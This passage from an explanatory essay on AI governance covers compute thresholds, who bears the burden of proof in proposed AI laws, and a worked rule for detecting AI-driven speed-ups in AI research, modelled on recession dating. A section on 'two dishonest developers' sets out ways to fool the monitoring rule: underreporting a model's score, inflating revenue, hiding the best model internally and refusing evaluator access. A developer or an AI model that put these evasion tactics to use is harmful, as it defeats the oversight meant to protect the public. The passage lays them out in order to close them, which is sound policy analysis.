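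The same threshold can produce false alarms as models that were once at the frontier become ordinary. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023. A pause on "advanced" AI that starts at 10²⁵ operations would cover a new model no better than GPT-4, which is three years old.

Later stages of training make this proxy less reliable, as they do with pretraining loss. California's law counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is better than counting pretraining alone, but an operation in one stage may add far more ability than an operation in another. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

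Neither law counts the computing a model uses once it is in service, although longer reasoning raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with no change to its training.

Computing thresholds are therefore better for deciding whom to examine than whom to punish. Under the European rule, roughly, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. California uses a computing threshold to decide which developers its law covers, then requires them to plan against a defined outcome. As reproduced by Counsel Stack, the law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Defining the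 risk by its outcome causes no problem there, because the duty to plan begins before anything goes wrong.

### Who has to prove it

Two laws with the same definition can have opposite effects if one requires the government to prove that a model is dangerous and the other requires the developer to prove that it is safe.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would mostly put the burden on developers. They would have to submit plans before they start and get approval before they deploy, according to Roll Call, and any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, according to Stan. In a criminal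 trial, the prosecution would still have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

The two systems differ most when nobody has good evidence. If no one has tested a model, the government loses under Anthropic's bill and the developer releases the model, whereas under the charter system the developer loses and can't release it.

When there is evidence, the standard of proof matters as much as who bears the burden. Suppose tests leave a 20% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe. If the standard is "more likely than not", the government can't prove the model dangerous and the developer can prove it safe, so moving the burden to the developer doesn't change the outcome. A precautionary law also has to set a high standard, such as 99% confidence in safety. By the earlier formula for when to act, a legislator should want that standard if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

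Criminal penalties, by contrast, require proof "beyond reasonable doubt". If that means about 95% certainty, it suits cases where a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That makes it a good standard for imprisoning someone but a very poor one for deciding whether to release a possible superintelligence. The sponsors would do better to rely on the charter to stop dangerous systems and reserve prison for people who build without one, since a missing charter is easy to prove.

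Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House draft from June, treats the risk from a model as acceptable if safeguards ensure that its expected benefits outweigh the risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. At a 6% chance, the expected damage would be $60 billion and the model would fail. The result depends on a forecast of benefits, which the developer is best placed to make but has reason to exaggerate. The calculation also doesn't work for extinction, which has no agreed dollar value.

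Anthropic's rule favours any developer with a model ready to sell, and customers who want it soon. It especially helps developers who test very little, because the government has to find the evidence itself. The word "imminent" helps them too, since a model that criminals would need a year to exploit may not qualify. Opponents of the ban think the burden of proof belongs with the government. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, argues that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that a ban would only give China the lead.

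The charter system favours people who would be harmed by a catastrophe but don't share in the profits. It also favours large companies that can afford the paperwork, and foreign developers outside the reach of American law. It gives officials a great deal of power, partly because the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. An administration or Congress that wanted to prolong the pause could leave a few posts empty.

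## A worked specification from start to finish

Suppose several AI companies sign an agreement on what to do if AI begins to sharply speed up its own development. At the first signs, they will admit extra inspectors. If a panel confirms the speed-up, they will all stop training larger models for 90 days. The illustrative definition below would suit such an agreement, but anyone writing a real one should debate every number in it.

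### A first draft

The concept is that AI's contribution makes at least one company's models improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without it. Such a company makes progress in two years that would otherwise take three.

This stops short of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would have to keep accelerating even if computing power stayed fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings about Anthropic make it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an explosion will follow, because computing power for experiments could still run short. A speed-up would come first and is easier to observe.

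Anthropic's own threshold is a factor of 2, and people have already argued over a figure just below it. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. A threshold of 1.5 would lead to the same argument over a figure like 1.48, but earlier, when there is more time to act.

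The draft uses three indicators.

| Indicator | Threshold | Source | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test: the longest 50% time horizon of any released model | Doubles at least every four months | METR | Epoch AI's public index, rising 1.5 times as fast as before |
| Inside figure: a company's best score on a fixed set of benchmarks, including unreleased models | Rises 1.5 times as fast as over the preceding 18 months | An evaluator with inside access | A government AI institute with the same access |
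| Economic figure: the leading AI companies' combined revenue | Grows at least fivefold | Company filings | Figures that an auditor has certified |

Revenue is the least direct of the three, but customers tend to pay more when models improve faster, and Lifland and colleagues already use revenue as an alternative to time horizons in their forecasts.

The measurement window is the latest 12 months, and an accounting firm checks the indicators at the end of each quarter. A shorter window would react sooner but would pick up more noise. For example, Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that the interval for its successor, two and a half months later, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon could have barely moved in that time or grown thirteenfold.

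### Two out of three

The draft raises an alarm when two of the three indicators pass their thresholds. Suppose that at any one check each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm if the event has not happened, and an 80% chance of detecting it if it has. If *p* is the chance that one indicator fires, and the indicators err independently, the chance that at least two fire is

3 × *p*² × (1 − *p*) + *p*³.

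This gives a false alarm rate of 2.8% and a detection rate of 89.6%. Of the rules below, only two out of three beats a single indicator on both.

| Rule | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.2% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 89.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51.2% |

In practice the errors would not be independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four public measures and found that progress had sped up on three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had less early data. A better training method could therefore trigger both the public test and the inside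 figure even if AI had done none of the research. If the new models sold well, it could trigger the revenue indicator too.

To see what shared errors cost, suppose that half the time all three indicators give the same reading, right or wrong, and that they are independent the rest of the time. The false alarm rate becomes

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%,

and detection falls to 84.8%, so half of the gain over a single indicator has gone. If the event has a 20% chance of being under way when the firm checks, 89% of alarms are real with independent errors and 77% with half-shared ones. A single indicator would manage 67%.

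Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. The firm would check 12 times over three years. With a 6.4% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one would be about 55% if the checks were independent. The checks overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still far too high for a rule that stops an industry's training runs, so someone has to review each alarm before the pause begins.

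### How economists date recessions

American economists use both a fast rule and a slow committee to identify recessions. The committee belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, and defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008), the decline normally shows in output, income, employment, industrial production, and wholesale and retail sales. The committee has no formula for combining these measures. Its members judge whether the decline is large enough, then choose the month in which activity peaked.

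On 28 November 2008 the members decided on a conference call that economic activity had peaked in December 2007, and they published the decision three days later (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008*). By then the recession was a year old and the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed. *Official BCDC Announcements* shows that a delay of about a year is normal.

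| Turning point | Announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months |
| Low point, November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
| Peak, December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months |
| Low point, June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |

The committee announced the 2001 recession in the same month that it later chose as the recession's end. It waits mainly because government agencies revise their figures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008). In April 2010 it met and declined to name a date. Outsiders have to wait, but they can check the decision, because the full announcement, NBER (2008), lists the data and the calculations needed to reproduce them.

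The economist Claudia Sahm designed a faster rule so that the government could send households money automatically as a recession began. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. Anyone can apply it the morning the monthly jobs report comes out.

The Sahm rule signaled a recession on 2 August 2024. Unemployment had risen from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). Sahm doubted her own rule that day, saying that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, *This recession indicator is flashing red*, 2024). No recession followed, so the signal seems to have been false.

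The probable reason is that the unemployment rate can rise without anyone losing a job. The labour force grows when people who were not looking for work start to look (Vanek Smith, 2024, *How reliable is the Sahm rule as a recession indicator?*). In a labour force of 160 million with 3.6% unemployed, if another million people start looking for work and have not yet found any, the rate rises to 4.2%, enough to trigger the rule. In 2001 and 2008, by contrast, the rate was rising mostly because more people were unemployed, not because the labour force had grown (Econbrowser, 2024).

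Rounding also affected the July 2024 result. The usual calculation gives 0.53, but one analyst got 0.49 using unrounded unemployment rates, according to the encyclopaedia article *Sahm rule*. Employ America objects to treating 0.5 as the line between safe and dangerous. It prefers the approach of the economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez, who combine unemployment with job vacancies and convert the result into a probability of recession. That probability rises from zero at 0.3 points to 100% at 0.8, so a reading of 0.5 means a 40% chance.

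The AI companies' agreement could use the same pair of methods. The mechanical rule raises a provisional alarm within 30 days of the end of a quarter. The alarm brings in inspectors, and the companies can send them home if the alarm proves false. Then a panel of three people, named in advance and with no stake in the result, has 120 days to decide whether AI caused the speed-up. The mechanical rule can't establish the cause, just as Sahm's rule can't distinguish a layoff from a new job seeker. The panel publishes a probability, and the pause begins if it exceeds 50%. The panel may also answer "not yet", as the NBER committee did in 2010.

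If the panel rejects 80% of false alarms and confirms 95% of real ones, the chance of a mistaken pause falls from 6.4% to 1.3% at each check, and detection falls from 84.8% to 80.6%. The panel can't take as long as the NBER committee. A company moving twice as fast as before would make two years of ordinary progress during 12 months of deliberation, compared with eight months of progress during 120 days.

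A company may appeal once, within 14 days, to three reserve members, who have 30 days to decide. They consider only errors in the data or in applying the rule, because reopening the whole judgment would make them a second panel. The agreement expires on 31 December 2029, by which time METR will probably have changed its tasks again.

### Running the draft against the past

The draft should stay silent for GPT-4 in 2023, since hardly anyone thinks that AI was speeding up AI research then. It doesn't.

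| | GPT-4, 2023 | Late 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles every | Just under 4 months: yes | 3.4 months: yes | 3.6 months: yes |
| Inside speed-up | No sign of any: no | About 1.15: no | 1.9: yes |
| Revenue growth | Far above fivefold: yes | 4.7-fold: no | 8-fold: yes |
| Draft rule | Alarm | Silent | Alarm |

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the longest time horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about five minutes for GPT-4 a year later. OpenAI's revenue rose from tens of millions of dollars in 2022 to about a billion in 2023. Both figures grew quickly because they started from almost nothing. Nobody published an inside index that early, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers a substitute: the amount of code each of its engineers produced. This stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and reached eight times its 2024 level in the second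 quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the flat output through 2024 is fairly good evidence that AI was not yet contributing much.

The time horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to about five in November. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In December 2025 the 12-month window would have held ten months at the old pace and two at the new one, so the inside figure would have been (10 × 1 + 2 × 1.9)/12, or 1.15.

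By the same arithmetic, the inside figure would have passed 1.5 around late May 2026. At its end-of-June check, the firm would have found two indicators over their thresholds, and it would have raised the alarm in July, more than three months before METR's findings came out. But an evaluator would have needed the data by then, and METR began work at Anthropic only on 12 August. That work took more than eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

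A panel in July might have said "not yet", because METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, and they estimate 1.7 for November. The panel's November finding would have been positive but far from certain. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI, which lowers its interval from 1.5 to 2.8 to about 1.4 to 2.3, and this still includes values below the threshold.

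METR's headline figure for autumn 2026 is 27 hours, up from five hours a year earlier. That is a 5.4-fold rise, or a doubling every 4.9 months, which is too slow to meet the threshold. But METR used different tasks for the two estimates, so the rule has to rely on the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report.

The eightfold revenue growth, annualized from part of 2026, could arise without any company's growth rate increasing. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Suppose OpenAI starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The draft's indicator would be triggered in the third year even though both companies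 had grown at constant rates.

### Two dishonest developers

A hypothetical developer is a year behind its rivals and wants them paused. The time horizon has already passed its threshold, so the developer needs only one more indicator to pass. Its models' real scores rise steadily, from 100 to 110 to 120 in successive years. If it tests the middle model in a poor set-up and reports 107, its progress appears to speed up by a factor of 1.86, from 7 points a year to 13.

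METR had to consider an innocent version of this problem. It estimated 1.9 for Anthropic but only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation it offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. The remedy is for the evaluator to run the old and new models itself, in the same set-up.

The developer could also inflate its revenue, for example by paying a chip supplier that then spends the money on the developer's AI services. The final wording therefore excludes sales to a company's investors and suppliers.

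A leading developer that wanted to hide the event and avoid the pause could keep its best model for internal research. The public test would then never include that model, and revenue would hardly change. If the developer also refused to let the evaluator in, it would avoid the pause, because the draft has no rule for missing figures. Partial access can also leave gaps. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

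Treating a missing figure as meeting the threshold would stop the leading developer from avoiding a pause by withholding it, but a developer that is behind could then refuse access to get everyone paused. A refusal should therefore count, but any pause that depends on it should bind only the company that refused.

The leader could also evade the threshold by speeding up gradually. The draft compares each year with the preceding 18 months, so a company that speeds up by 30% a year never reaches a ratio of 1.5, even though after three years it is moving 2.2 times as fast. Fixing the baseline to stated dates prevents this.

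The revised rule sets minimum starting points to avoid false alarms like the one for GPT-4. It ignores growth from a time horizon of less than an hour or from annual revenue of less than $1 billion. It also compares each company's revenue growth with its own past growth, which removes the effect of Anthropic's rising share.

With these changes, no indicator fires in 2023 or in late 2025, when the longest time horizon had already been above an hour since March. The rule still raises an alarm for autumn 2026, based on the time horizon and the inside figure. These results support the rule less than they appear to, because the new conditions were chosen to fit these cases, and any rule can be made to fit three past cases if it has enough conditions.

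### The final wording

1. The event occurs when AI's own contribution makes a company's models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI.

2. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the accounting firm checks three indicators over the latest 12 months. It raises a provisional alarm if at least two of these statements are true:
   - The longest 50% time horizon among released models doubled at least every four months on a single set of tasks, starting from one hour or more. METR supplies the figure.
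   - A company's best models, released or not, gained points on a fixed index at least 1.5 times as fast as its models did between March 2024 and October 2025. An evaluator with inside access runs all the models itself, in the same set-up, and publishes its estimate with a range.
   - A company that started with annual revenue of at least $1 billion multiplied it by at least 1.5 times the previous year's factor. Company filings supply the figure, and sales to the company's investors and suppliers do not count.

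3. If a source publishes nothing for two quarters, the firm uses Epoch AI's public index (rising 1.5 times as fast as in the same baseline period), a government AI institute with inside access, or auditor-certified revenue, respectively.

4. If a company withholds a figure or access for 60 days, the firm treats that indicator as having fired, and the panel may assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company. A pause that depends on a refusal binds only the company that refused.

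5. An alarm admits inspectors to every company that signed. The evaluator may also call the panel without an alarm.

6. Within 120 days the panel publishes its reasons, the probability that the event has occurred, and the month in which it probably began. A probability above 50% starts the 90-day pause. The panel may instead answer "not yet" and look again after 90 days.

7. A company may appeal within 14 days over errors in the data or in applying these rules. The three reserve members decide within 30 days, and the pause continues until they do.

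8. The definition expires on 31 December 2029. The panel finishes any case already open.

| Question | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider observe it? | Partly | Two indicators are public, but the most informative one needs inside access |
| Does it yield a date? | Yes | The alarm has a date, and the panel names a starting month |
| Can it be applied in time to act? | Mostly | The alarm takes up to 30 days after a quarter ends, and the panel up to 120 more |
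| Would two judges agree? | On the alarm, yes | They could still disagree about how much of the speed-up AI caused |
| Is it hard to fake or suppress? | Fairly | Refusing access no longer works, but a company could still hide a model from the evaluator |
| Does it track what people care about? | Fairly | It measures faster progress, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and says little about danger |
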